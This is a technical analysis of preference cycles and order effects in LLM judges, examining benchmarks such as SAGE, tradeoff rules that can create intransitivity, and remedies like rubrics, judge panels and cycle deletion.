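Reasoning could then make fewer verdicts depend on order while making the remaining averages more arbitrary. This fits where the extra cycles occurred, since cycles rose from 22 to 46 on ambiguous prompts and stayed at 1 on consistent prompts. But it is a conjecture, and checking it would require comparing the judge's probabilities with and without reasoning.

The checklist made little difference when the judge gave only a verdict. With both the checklist and reasoning, there were five cycles on consistent prompts instead of one. Also letting the judge declare ties made more verdicts depend on order, and 10 of the 181 remaining consistent prompts had a violation. These prompts are better candidates for real intransitivity than the ambiguous ones, but they are too few to rule out chance.

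### Separating order effects from cycles in SAGE

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces SAGE, a benchmark that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions from a test set for reward models and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers. The easy set comes from six models of very different ability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B. The hard set comes entirely from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so its answers are much closer in quality.

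Six answers make 15 pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. It may also call a tie. SAGE reports two measures:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two verdicts do not match. This includes picking A in one order and B in the other, and also picking A in one order and calling a tie in the other.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

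SAGE presents IPI as a measure of consistency on single pairs, and TOV as a measure of consistency across the whole set. But TOV also counts the mismatches that IPI measures. In a consistent ranking, the two verdicts on a pair must match, so every mismatched pair needs at least one change. The number of mismatched pairs is 15 × IPI, and therefore

TOV ≥ 15 × IPI

The table applies this bound to the published averages for five of the 13 judges.

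| Judge | Easy: 15 × IPI | Easy: TOV | Hard: 15 × IPI | Hard: TOV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.08 | 1.091 | 3.75 | 4.079 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.15 | 2.158 | 6.54 | 6.700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.40 | 2.485 | 6.90 | 7.756 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.19 | 4.430 | 6.96 | 7.687 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 | 3.410 | 8.60 | 8.869 |

By this calculation, mismatched pairs account for at least 94% of TOV on the easy set and at least 89% on the hard set for every judge SAGE tested. A high TOV therefore mostly reflects verdicts that change between the two orders, and it is weak evidence of whether the judge would produce cycles without those changes.

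The remainder is not a count of cycles. Some of it comes from violations that involve ties, and some from mismatched pairs that need two changes instead of one. For example, if the judge picks whichever response is shown first both times but the rest of the ranking requires a tie, both verdicts must change. A single pair can also belong to several cycles, so correcting that pair may remove more than one cycle.

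The remainder does limit how many questions can have a cycle that holds in both orders. Breaking such a cycle takes two changes, because the two verdicts on each of its pairs already match, so the share of questions with one can be at most half the gap between TOV and 15 × IPI. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, that limit is about 1% of easy questions and 16% of hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, it is about 1% and 8%. The true shares could be much lower, and each question has 20 triples in which a cycle could occur.

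### How much of the disagreement is really about order?

IPI mixes order effects with random changes of verdict. To estimate the randomness, the SAGE researchers repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each. They estimated that a verdict differs from the most common one for its pair at most 3% of the time. If this applied to Gemini-2.5-Pro, randomness alone could cause mismatches on up to about 6% of pairs. The model's measured mismatch rates were 7.2% on the easy set and 25.0% on the hard set. Randomness could therefore explain most of the mismatches on the easy set, but not on the hard set unless verdicts on close calls are much noisier than average.

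Results for the small model Qwen3-4B suggest that sampling noise is not the main cause of mismatches on the hard set. Its mismatch rate there stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. If sampling noise caused most of the mismatches, the rate should have been lower at low temperatures.

Asking for an explanation affected judges differently. When SAGE asked for only a verdict, Qwen3-30B's mismatch rate on the hard set rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%. Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced order effects, but that result therefore does not hold for every judge.

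Even a repeatable mismatch may not come from a general preference for one position. When two responses are close in quality, swapping them might tip the verdict toward the first position for one pair and the second for another. Brocai and Becker checked for a general preference by recording which position won whenever a swap changed the verdict. Without such a preference, each position should win about half the time.

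When swapping the order changed a verdict, most judges had favored the same position nearly every time, but which position depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini's verdict on two reading passages changed, it had picked whichever passage came first in 97% of cases. On student essays, it had picked whichever came first in only 3%. Both Ministral models also switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second. A correction for order bias estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another. Showing both orders avoids this problem because it does not require knowing which position the judge favors.

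GPT-5.4 nano was less one-sided on the reading passages. Its verdict changed on 22% of pairs, and the first position won in 61% of those cases. Up to 78% of the changes could therefore be split evenly between the two positions, with a preference for the first position accounting for the rest. Random variation could produce the even split, which is plausible here because Brocai and Becker could not make the OpenAI models fully deterministic.

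## How can a real tradeoff between qualities produce a cycle?

A sharp conflict between qualities can exist without producing a cycle. Suppose a judge rates each response for helpfulness, accuracy and style, combines the three ratings by a fixed formula, and picks the response with the higher result. Its preferences cannot cycle because each response has one score, as in a conventional reward model.

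| Response | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Style | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If helpfulness counts for 50%, accuracy for 30% and style for 20%, A scores 2.3, C scores 1.9 and B scores 1.8, so the judge ranks them A, C, B. Other weights give other rankings, and equal weights give a three-way tie, but no set of weights gives a cycle. There would also be no cycle if the judge multiplied the ratings, or gave a zero to any response with an accuracy below 2. Changing the weights from prompt to prompt wouldn't create one either, because a cycle only involves responses to the same prompt.

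A conflict between qualities therefore leads to a cycle only if the judge counts how many qualities each response wins, or if the importance of a quality depends on which two responses the judge is comparing. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes merging several objectives into one measure as a common source of cycles. That is right if the judge merges them into one verdict per pair, but merging them into one score per response rules cycles out.

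### Counting wins

Suppose the judge picks whichever response is better on at least two of the three qualities, as in the earlier example about the sky. A beats C on helpfulness and accuracy, C beats B on helpfulness and style, and B beats A on accuracy and style.

When a judge prefers whichever of two responses is better on more qualities, three responses compared on three qualities can form a cycle only if each is the worst of the three on one quality. A compromise response that is never the worst therefore prevents a cycle. Two qualities can't produce a cycle, because a response has to be at least as good on both to win.

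Some judges seem to count wins even when told not to. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the results of two answers on five pass-or-fail criteria. The instructions banned majority voting and told the models to withhold a verdict if each answer passed a criterion that the other failed. The models still named a winner in between 9% and 81% of the 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the two, and that answer had always won more criteria.

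However, counting wins could not have produced cycles in this experiment, because the criteria were pass-or-fail. The answer that wins more of these criteria is the one that passes more of them, so counting wins gives the same result as comparing totals. Telling the two methods apart would require criteria with at least three levels, as in the table above. The six models also had no reasoning step. When Pan and colleagues tested models with reasoning turned on, those models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

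### Ignoring small differences

A judge might reasonably treat a small difference in accuracy as no difference. Suppose it goes by accuracy if the gap is more than 6 points out of 100, and by style otherwise.

| Response | Accuracy | Style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 3 |

A and B are 5 points apart in accuracy, which the judge ignores, so style decides and B wins. B and C are also 5 points apart, so style decides again and C wins. But A and C are 10 points apart, so accuracy decides and A wins. The verdicts form a cycle because two gaps small enough for the judge to ignore add up to one that is not. Amos Tversky tested people for such a rule in a 1969 experiment. A judge that falls back on length when two responses seem equally good follows the same rule, with length in place of style.

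This cycle appears only when the accuracy gaps between A and B and between B and C are each 6 points or less and the gap between A and C is more than 6. A and C must therefore be more than 6 and at most 12 points apart. If the accuracies were 90, 75 and 60, accuracy would decide every pair and the judge would rank the responses A, B, C. If they were 77, 75 and 73, style would decide every pair and the ranking would be C, B, A.

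The cycle arises because the judge applies the threshold to the gap between two responses' accuracies. A judge could instead sort the accuracies into fixed bands, such as 66–71, 72–77 and 78–83, and use style only to separate responses in the same band. That never produces a cycle, because each response keeps the same band and style rating in every comparison. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary, so accuracies of 77 and 78 would fall in different bands even though 72 and 77 would share one.

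### Going by whatever stands out

The judge's attention might also shift to whichever quality differs most visibly between the two responses. In the first table, A and B differ by 2 points on helpfulness and by 1 on the other qualities. A judge that went only by the largest difference would pick A over B on helpfulness, B over C on accuracy, and C over A on style.

A judge that decides by the largest difference on any one quality can produce a cycle that runs in the opposite direction to the one from counting wins. The direction always reverses when the three responses in a cycle have equal totals on three qualities and no two of them tie on any quality. If one response leads another on one quality and trails on two, its lead must equal the two deficits combined, so it is the largest difference. The direction of a cycle could therefore help identify the judge's rule if researchers had reliable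 ratings for each quality.

Some evidence suggests that judges' criteria shift in this way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced SAGE, calls it "situational preference" when a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test for this, the researchers had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. They report that this made the judges substantially more consistent.

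But most of the inconsistency that SAGE measures comes from verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped. Written criteria might steady a judge's verdict on a single pair without affecting whether it weighs qualities differently from pair to pair. The improvement fits with shifting attention, but counting cycles that hold in both orders would be a better test.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) shows that changing the criterion can reverse a verdict. It tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on pairs where either response could be better, depending on the criterion in the prompt. The models could pick either response, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion favored one response than when it favored the other. The paper attributes this to a bias toward what most people prefer. Because the experiment supplied the criterion,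 it does not show that judges switch criteria by themselves.

### Why these cycles also gather at near-ties

Counting wins can produce a cycle even when the responses have different totals. The three responses in the first table all have a total of 6, but if A's helpfulness were 9 instead of 3, every verdict would be the same. Cycles are much more likely when the totals are close, though. If all nine ratings are independent draws from the same normal distribution, 5.6% of triples form a cycle, which is the one in 18 from the voting paradox. Among triples with equal totals, about 22% do.

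That 22% is nearly the 25% that coin flips would produce, even though this judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair. A judge that goes by the largest difference has the same rate, because with equal totals its verdicts are always the reverse of this judge's.

*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves a related result for elections in which many voters rank the candidates at random. The chance of a voting paradox is already substantial in these elections, and it rises to its worst possible level when the vote between every pair of candidates is almost tied.

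Either noise or a tradeoff could therefore explain why cycles are more common among closely matched responses. Xu and colleagues' result for GPT-4-Turbo fits both explanations. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that cycles in preference data commonly arise at near-ties between answers that differ in style but have similar substance. Such answers are hard to tell apart in overall quality, and a fallback on style would also have the most influence on them.

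Noise produces more cycles as the responses get closer, right up to a three-way tie, whereas the threshold rule produces none once all the accuracies are within 6 points of each other. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by editing three answers so that their accuracy converges while their style stays the same.

### A dataset of deliberate cycles

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the vector model described earlier, built their test data by deliberately changing the criterion from pair to pair. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates several responses to each prompt separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for triples in which A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third. In each pair, they then labeled the response rated higher on that pair's criterion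 as the preferred one.

Two criteria can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose C is more honest than A, and A is more honest than B, but B is more helpful than C. A judge that compares the first two pairs on honesty and the last on helpfulness will prefer C to A, A to B, and B to C.

The four datasets had between 216 and 363 instances each. The vector model got its perfect score on comparisons not used in training, but they came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, so it may not score as well on new prompts.

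The result shows that a model can represent cycles of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given enough dimensions, their model can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs. That includes cycles caused by repeated mistakes, so a good fit isn't evidence of what caused a cycle.

The result also does not show that people or judges have cyclic preferences, because the researchers chose the criterion for each link and the labels do not record which response anyone preferred overall. A response could win its link by scoring one point higher on honesty while scoring lower on the other three criteria.

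The vector model also beat the single-score model on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preference pairs, by 82.3% to 74.9% with a small base model and by 91.9% to 90.6% with a larger one. This isn't evidence of cycles either, because RewardBench tests separate pairs rather than triples, so a single-score model could in principle get all of them right.

### Cycles between accuracy, speed and length

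Real measurements contain conflicts that would produce cycles if a judge counted wins. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for these conflicts in HELM, a public collection of language-model test results. They used the results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They compared the models in pairs without an AI judge, and the winner of each pair was the model with the better value on most metrics.

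The table shows one cycle they found, on the Formal Logic exam. Shorter times and shorter outputs count as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Choosing the model that wins on more measures therefore produces a cycle, but it treats all three differences as equally important. GPT-3.5's win over GPT-4 is hard to defend, because most people would accept a delay of 0.08 seconds and a length difference of a fraction of a byte to get 65% of the questions right instead of 40%.

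Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less surprising given the size of the search, which covered 20 combinations of three metrics and, with 22 models, up to 1,540 combinations of three models. Each subject therefore had as many as 30,800 chances to produce a cycle.

A separate analysis gives a better idea of how common cycles are. The researchers took selected groups of three models and three metrics at a time, and the majority verdicts formed a cycle in 1.7% of cases. Random rankings would produce one in 5.6%.

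The average covers sets of metrics with very different cycle rates. Four of the six metrics in this analysis were near-identical measures of accuracy, which rarely disagree. Sets of three accuracy metrics produced no cycles. When the researchers combined one accuracy metric with time and length, 19% of cases had a cycle, although this figure includes groups of up to nine models, and larger groups have more chances to contain a cycle.

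Chance can also create cycles of this kind. Gordienko and colleagues took cases in which accuracy, time and length gave a consistent ranking, resampled the exam questions, and recalculated the metrics. On average, 5.6% of the new samples had a cycle. Even when the metrics really conflict, a particular cycle may depend on which questions were on the exam.

### Is a tradeoff cycle a defect?

One objection to cycles is that someone can exploit them. In the cycle from counting wins, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. If two responses meet first and the winner faces the third, the response that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever sets the schedule chooses the winner. A developer who replaced a chatbot whenever a new version beat the old one could pay for three upgrades, going from A to B to C and back to A.

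Cycles also undermine the usual approach to training. *Back to Blackwell* points out that if every response loses to some other response, the chatbot has no best response to learn.

Another objection is that the judge throws away information. A judge that counts wins ignores the size of each difference, so B can beat A by being one point better on accuracy and on style, even if A's helpfulness is 9 and B's is 1. The threshold rule ignores small differences in accuracy even when they add up, and a judge that goes by the largest difference ignores every other quality. In each case, a judge that used all of its ratings could avoid the cycle.

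However, using all of the ratings requires someone to decide how much weight each quality gets, and the judge's instructions often don't specify this. Pan and colleagues argue that the judge can name a winner if every set of weights the instructions allow favors the same response, but otherwise it should state which extra assumption it is making. In their example, two answers explain how to get to a campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if options and cost get 70% of the weight, and the second wins by the same margin if choosing one option and being brief get 70%.

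A judge that named a winner only when all the permitted weights agreed would never produce a cycle, because if every set of weights puts A above B and B above C, every set also puts A above C. If the instructions allowed any choice of weights, this judge would name no winner for any of the three pairs in the first table. On this view, the tradeoff is acceptable, but it is a mistake to demand a winner for every pair when the instructions don't determine one.

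Adding assumptions has a drawback too, because the extra verdicts can match raters' choices less often. Pan and colleagues tried partial weights on HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings. This decided another 2.5% of comparisons, but the new verdicts disagreed with the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time. The disagreement rate was only 0.9% when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

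HELM-style leaderboards often average each model's rank across the metrics. This always gives a ranking without cycles, but adding another model can reverse the order of two models already on the list. In one subject, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, a weaker but fairly fast model. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude lost a place on speed, and it fell below GPT-3.5 overall. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

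Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any method that works only from rankings has a problem of this kind if it handles every possible combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one metric decide everything. It must sometimes either fail to give a consistent ranking or let a third option affect the order of the other two. Adding up scores avoids this, but it requires putting points of accuracy and seconds of waiting on the same scale, and choosing that scale is a value judgment.

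Developers can also train a chatbot without ranking all responses in a single order. When three responses form a cycle, choosing each one a third of the time guarantees at least an even chance of winning against any of them. *Back to Blackwell* extends this idea to several criteria by training the chatbot to do well against similar chatbots on its weakest criterion. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. A method that combined the criteria into one weighted score reached 42.5. But that method also scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, so the handling of cycles may not explain the whole difference.

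Liu and colleagues instead treat cycles as inconsistencies to correct. They train single-score reward models on human-checked data and use them to help decide which of millions of other preference labels to keep, reverse or drop. Their best model averaged 88.6% over seven benchmarks, higher than all the earlier reward models they compared it with, so single scores are good enough for much of what developers need.

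The filter does not distinguish tradeoffs from errors, though. A single-score model disagrees with at least one label in every cycle, whether or not there was a good reason for that label. Benchmarks that designate a correct winner are also unlikely to show what the filter has lost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded labels may be neither wrong nor useless.

A developer may need to choose one response even when none beats all the others. Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, then choosing from that group according to the purpose. In the first table, A, B and C would all make the shortlist, and a developer building a medical chatbot might choose B because it is the most accurate.

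## What do attempts to remove cycles reveal about their cause?

A remedy can help identify the cause of cycles if it affects only one possible cause. For example, asking a judge about one quality at a time should remove cycles that come from conflicts between qualities, but not cycles that come from random mistakes. Most researchers who have tried to remove cycles wanted to improve the judges rather than explain the cycles, and their remedies often change several things at once.

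### Judging checklist items separately

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of judging pairs of responses with a checklist. They used 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a list of requirements written by a language model. One judge read the whole checklist and gave each pair a single score, while the other judged the pair on each item separately. Both judges used Qwen3-14B, and Qwen2.5-7B generated all the responses.

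Judging checklist items separately should remove the cycles if conflicts between items caused all of them, but the cycles should persist if errors caused them. In the experiment, cycles and prompts on which no response beat all the others both became less common but did not disappear.

The drop fits the tradeoff explanation, but noise could also produce it. Many checklist items are easy to judge, such as whether an answer is a single sentence. If two responses both pass, the judge can score them as equal every time, and an exact tie cannot be a link in a cycle. Exact ties are rare when the judge compares overall quality. The researchers' judge averages several scores for each pair, so even when it cannot tell two responses apart, the average will usually favor one slightly, and three such slight preferences can form a cycle.

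The remaining cycles cannot come from conflicts between checklist items, but they could still come from conflicts within an item. The prompt for judging a single item also includes three general questions, about meeting the request, staying on topic and matching the tone, and its description of the top score includes "balancing all relevant aspects of the instruction". A later instruction is to focus on the item and ignore everything else, but a judge that followed the earlier parts of the prompt would still be weighing several qualities.

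Zhang and colleagues also found that both versions of the judge often produced cycles when there were many responses per prompt. Even a fairly accurate judge would do this. The table shows how often a prompt would have at least one cycle if the responses had a true order and the judge's errors were independent.

| Responses per prompt | Judge wrong on 5% of pairs | Judge choosing at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
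| 3 | 4.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 39.5% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 65.4% | Over 99.9% |

### Cycles within a single criterion

Gupta and Kumar had four judges compare summaries on one criterion at a time. Each judge compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The table gives the range across the judges.

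| Criterion | Triples with a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.8–4.1% | 33.3–50.0% |
| Consistency with the document | 1.2–3.6% | 36.7–63.3% |
| Fluency | 2.4–3.4% | 53.3–66.7% |
| Relevance | 1.1–2.9% | 36.7–53.3% |

Conflicts between these four criteria cannot explain the cycles, because the judge applied only one at a time. However, the experiment did not include a judge of overall quality for comparison, so it does not show whether separating the criteria reduced cycles.

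A judge can produce a cycle on a large share of documents by making very few mistakes on each. Eight summaries make 28 pairs. If a judge's verdicts otherwise follow a ranking, reversing its verdict on two summaries next to each other in the ranking creates no cycle, reversing it on summaries two places apart creates one, and reversing it on the best and worst summaries creates six. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share, with a cycle on 66.7% of documents for fluency. If its errors were spread evenly over the pairs, about one wrong verdict per document would produce its cycle rate of 3.3% and leave about half of the documents with a cycle.

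Two thirds is more than half, but with 30 documents the difference could be chance. It could also mean that the errors fall mostly on summaries ranked close together. Each of those errors creates fewer cycles, so the same total would be spread over more documents. The same judge's coherence results fit this pattern, with 13 or 14 cycles spread over ten documents and at most two in any one. One or two reversed verdicts would be enough to explain the cycles in each document.

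Gupta and Kumar call the violations sparse noise in one place, but elsewhere they say the pattern is "not random noise" because a few documents account for most of the cycles. Random errors can also cluster this way, because one wrong verdict can create several cycles in the same document and some documents have summaries that are closer in quality than others.

A single criterion may also combine several qualities. The judges compare summaries "in terms of coherence", but the prompt doesn't define coherence. One summary might put its sentences in a better order while another connects them more clearly. If such conflicts caused most of the cycles, broad criteria should produce more cycles than narrow ones. Yet fluency, arguably the narrowest of the four criteria, has the highest average cycle rate across the judges, at 2.9%, compared with about 2.1% for each of the others.

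Near-ties explain the fluency result more easily. Gupta and Kumar point out that the summaries are uniformly fluent, so a judge has little to distinguish. The judge also had to answer A or B and could not call a tie. But Mistral-Small does not fit this pattern, since its highest rate was on coherence.

Their data could support a stronger test because they queried each pair three times. They could separate cycles in which the three verdicts on every pair agreed from cycles in which some pairs split two to one. Frequent splits would suggest noise. Unanimous cycles would be better candidates for tradeoffs, but they could also come from repeated mistakes or order effects, since three queries can't be divided evenly between two presentation orders.

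A useful control would be a criterion with a measurable answer, such as which summary has fewer words. Word count is a single quantity, so it involves no tradeoff between qualities, and any cycles would have to be errors. If these cycles were as common as cycles in coherence judgments on equally close pairs, there would be little reason to suspect that a tradeoff causes the coherence cycles.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

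The judge could also keep all its criteria but apply the same ones to every pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this by having judges write one rubric per question. SAGE's standard prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

The rubric reduced mismatches between the two presentation orders by 16.1% and total ranking violations by 11.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that judges change their criteria from pair to pair.

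A judge that goes by accuracy when comparing A with B and by style when comparing B with C can produce a cycle, but it should still give the same verdict on A and B when they swap places. If cycles arise this way, a fixed rubric should mainly reduce the violations that remain when both orders give the same verdict. Instead, mismatches between the two orders fell by more than total violations did.

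Mismatches account for at least 89% of the violations SAGE counts, so a 16.1% drop in mismatches should by itself cut total violations by at least 14.3%. The total fell by only 11.0%, so the remaining violations must have increased by about 30% or more. This assumes that the 16.1% and 11.0% drops describe the same judgments. If they are averages of separate percentages for several judges, the inference may not hold.

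The remaining violations include contradictions that involve ties, so an increase does not necessarily mean more cycles. But if the rubric stopped the judge from changing its criteria between pairs, violations should fall. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added step-by-step reasoning, which made verdicts less dependent on order but increased cycles. When a judge becomes consistent on more pairs, more of its contradictions may appear between pairs rather than within them.

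Another version of the researchers' explanation fits the results better. A judge might take its criteria from whichever answer it reads first. For example, it might check the second answer for detail if the first is detailed, or for concision if the first is concise. A fixed rubric would then reduce mismatches between the verdicts in the two orders. The judge's criteria would really change, but because of the order of the answers rather than a stable tradeoff.

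Writing a rubric also gives the judge more time to think about the question, which could reduce mistakes whether or not its criteria were changing. Having the judge write a new rubric for each pair could separate these effects, because it would prepare just as much but its criteria could still vary between pairs. Only an advantage for the single rubric over the new ones would show that keeping the criteria fixed matters.

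### More reasoning

Extra reasoning should reduce cycles caused by careless mistakes. It should have little effect on cycles caused by real tradeoffs, or even increase them by bringing more qualities into the comparison. The SAGE paper reports a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Consistency improved with more reasoning, but the paper describes the gain as minor. Its consistency measures mostly reflect order mismatches, so the result is weak evidence about whether the judge produced fewer cycles.

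They also removed the explanation that judges normally write before a verdict. The effects on mismatches and on the remaining violations varied by judge. On the hard set, the remaining violations increased for five of the 13 judges and decreased for the other eight. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, mismatches fell slightly, from 25.0% to 24.4% of pairs, but the remaining violations rose from about 0.33 to 0.58 per question. Both fell for DeepSeek-V3.

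Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it a more consistent judge. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version violated transitivity in 44.61% of groups of four responses, compared with 20.26% for the original. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. If so, the extra violations are errors, but the training may also have changed many other things about the model.

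### Combining several judges

A panel of judges should be more consistent than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. SAGE combined Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B, whose mismatch rates on the hard set were 25.0%, 26.9% and 33.1%. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote would have a mismatch rate of about 14%. The actual rate was 24.5%, only 0.5 percentage points below that of the best single judge.

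Independent errors spread evenly across pairs therefore cannot explain most of the inconsistency. The judges might share an order bias or make the same mistakes. They might also all be guessing on the same near-ties, in which case a majority vote is as random as a single guess. The panel did slightly better on total violations, which fell by 4% on the hard set.

A panel of three weaker judges produced 15% fewer violations than its best member on the easy set, where the answers differ clearly in quality, but only 2% fewer on the hard set. This is consistent with the judges making some different mistakes on clear comparisons and having trouble with the same close ones.

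Debate produced mixed results. The researchers used ChatEval, a system in which several copies of one model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and discuss the answers before giving a verdict. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the mismatch rate on the hard set rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. With Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on the hard set but rose on the easy set.

In one debate, the first speaker wrongly said there was no evidence that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two accepted this, and the wrong answer won. Errors like this could make verdicts inconsistent. But giving each speaker a different role also introduces different priorities, so the added inconsistency could also come from conflicting criteria.

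### Replacing ties with probabilities

Wang and colleagues reduced violations by adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders, whereas their baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. They also tried keeping only the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

If most violations came from firm tradeoffs, changing the calculation should make little difference, because the judge would clearly favor A over B, B over C and C over A in either order. If violations came from how the baseline creates ties, the change should reduce them sharply. The table shows the share of groups of four responses with at least one violation.

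| Judge | Disagreements become ties | Probabilities added | Lower perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 6.56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 2.18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.01% | 6.26% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 4.48% |

The perplexity method removed between 62% and 70% of the violations, even though it does not average out order effects. This suggests that many of the baseline violations came from recording disagreements as ties. Wang and colleagues attribute most violations to ties rather than cycles.

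Even random tie-breaking could greatly reduce the number of violations. Suppose A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The baseline always counts this as a violation. If a coin flip decides each tie, a cycle appears only when B beats A and C beats B, which happens a quarter of the time. Random tie-breaking would therefore remove 75% of these violations without adding any information about quality.

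Random tie-breaking would also create new cycles among responses that all tie, so its net effect depends on how common each pattern is. Adding probabilities gives reductions of 55% to 81%, but a comparison with random tie-breaking is needed to show how much the probabilities contribute.

The same problem affects the improvement in accuracy. Adding probabilities increased agreement with the reference labels by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on the judge. But when the reference label isn't a tie, a tie verdict is always wrong, while a randomly chosen winner would be right half the time. So some of the gain would occur even if the new verdicts were guesses.

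Wang and colleagues also tested judgments of factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Averaged over the three criteria, the baseline had violations in 17.4% to 19.6% of triples, depending on the judge, and adding probabilities reduced this to 5.5% to 8.2%. Separating the criteria therefore left many contradictions that a different way of handling ties could remove. These rates include ties, so they do not show that cycles within one criterion are more common here than in SummEval.

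### Repairing a ranking

Another approach keeps the judge's verdicts and finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. Gupta and Kumar did this for the eight summarization systems and compared the resulting rankings with human rankings of coherence. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, the new ranking agreed with people on one more pair of systems than a ranking by share of wins did. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it agreed on one fewer. The other two judges' results did not change.

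Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the violations are sparse noise. But repair should also fail if the cycles are real tradeoffs, because there is then no correct order to recover. It should also have little effect if there are few cycles of any kind, because there is little to change.

The comparison also shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Mistral-Small's verdicts on coherence were fairly consistent, forming cycles on only 4.1% of triples. Yet its ranking agreed with the human one on only 15 of 28 pairs of systems, about as many as a random ranking would.

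### Deleting the comparisons that form cycles

Several research groups remove cyclic comparisons from their data. Yu and colleagues' method, ELSPR, discards comparisons that create cycles and trains a new judge on the rest. PGED, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), combines verdicts from several judges and then removes comparisons until no cycles remain. Both groups report better results, and Hu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that most cycles are noise.

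Deleting cycles can improve results even if every deleted verdict was correct. Suppose a tenth of the triples in a dataset are real cycles and the rest are transitive. A reward model that gives each response one score can match at most two of the three verdicts in each cycle, so it can match at most 96.7% of all the verdicts. If a developer deletes the cycles, the model can match all the remaining verdicts, because they fit a ranking.

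The usual tests share the bias toward treating cycles as errors. A judge trained on data without cycles will probably produce fewer of them, whether the deleted cycles were errors or tradeoffs. A judge compared with a reference ranking gets no credit for reproducing a real cycle, because a ranking cannot contain one. Hu and colleagues' proof that their method can recover the true preferences also assumes that those preferences contain no cycles.

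Results can also improve without deleting cycles. The training method in *Back to Blackwell* allows for cyclic preferences, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with both versions of their judge. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot trained with separate judgments for each checklist item scored 49.2, while the one trained with a single verdict on the whole checklist scored 44.2. On AlpacaEval, the scores were almost identical, at 55.4 and 55.3. Improved results after removing cycles are therefore not enough to show that cycles are noise, since these gains could equally be taken as evidence that cycles are worth keeping.

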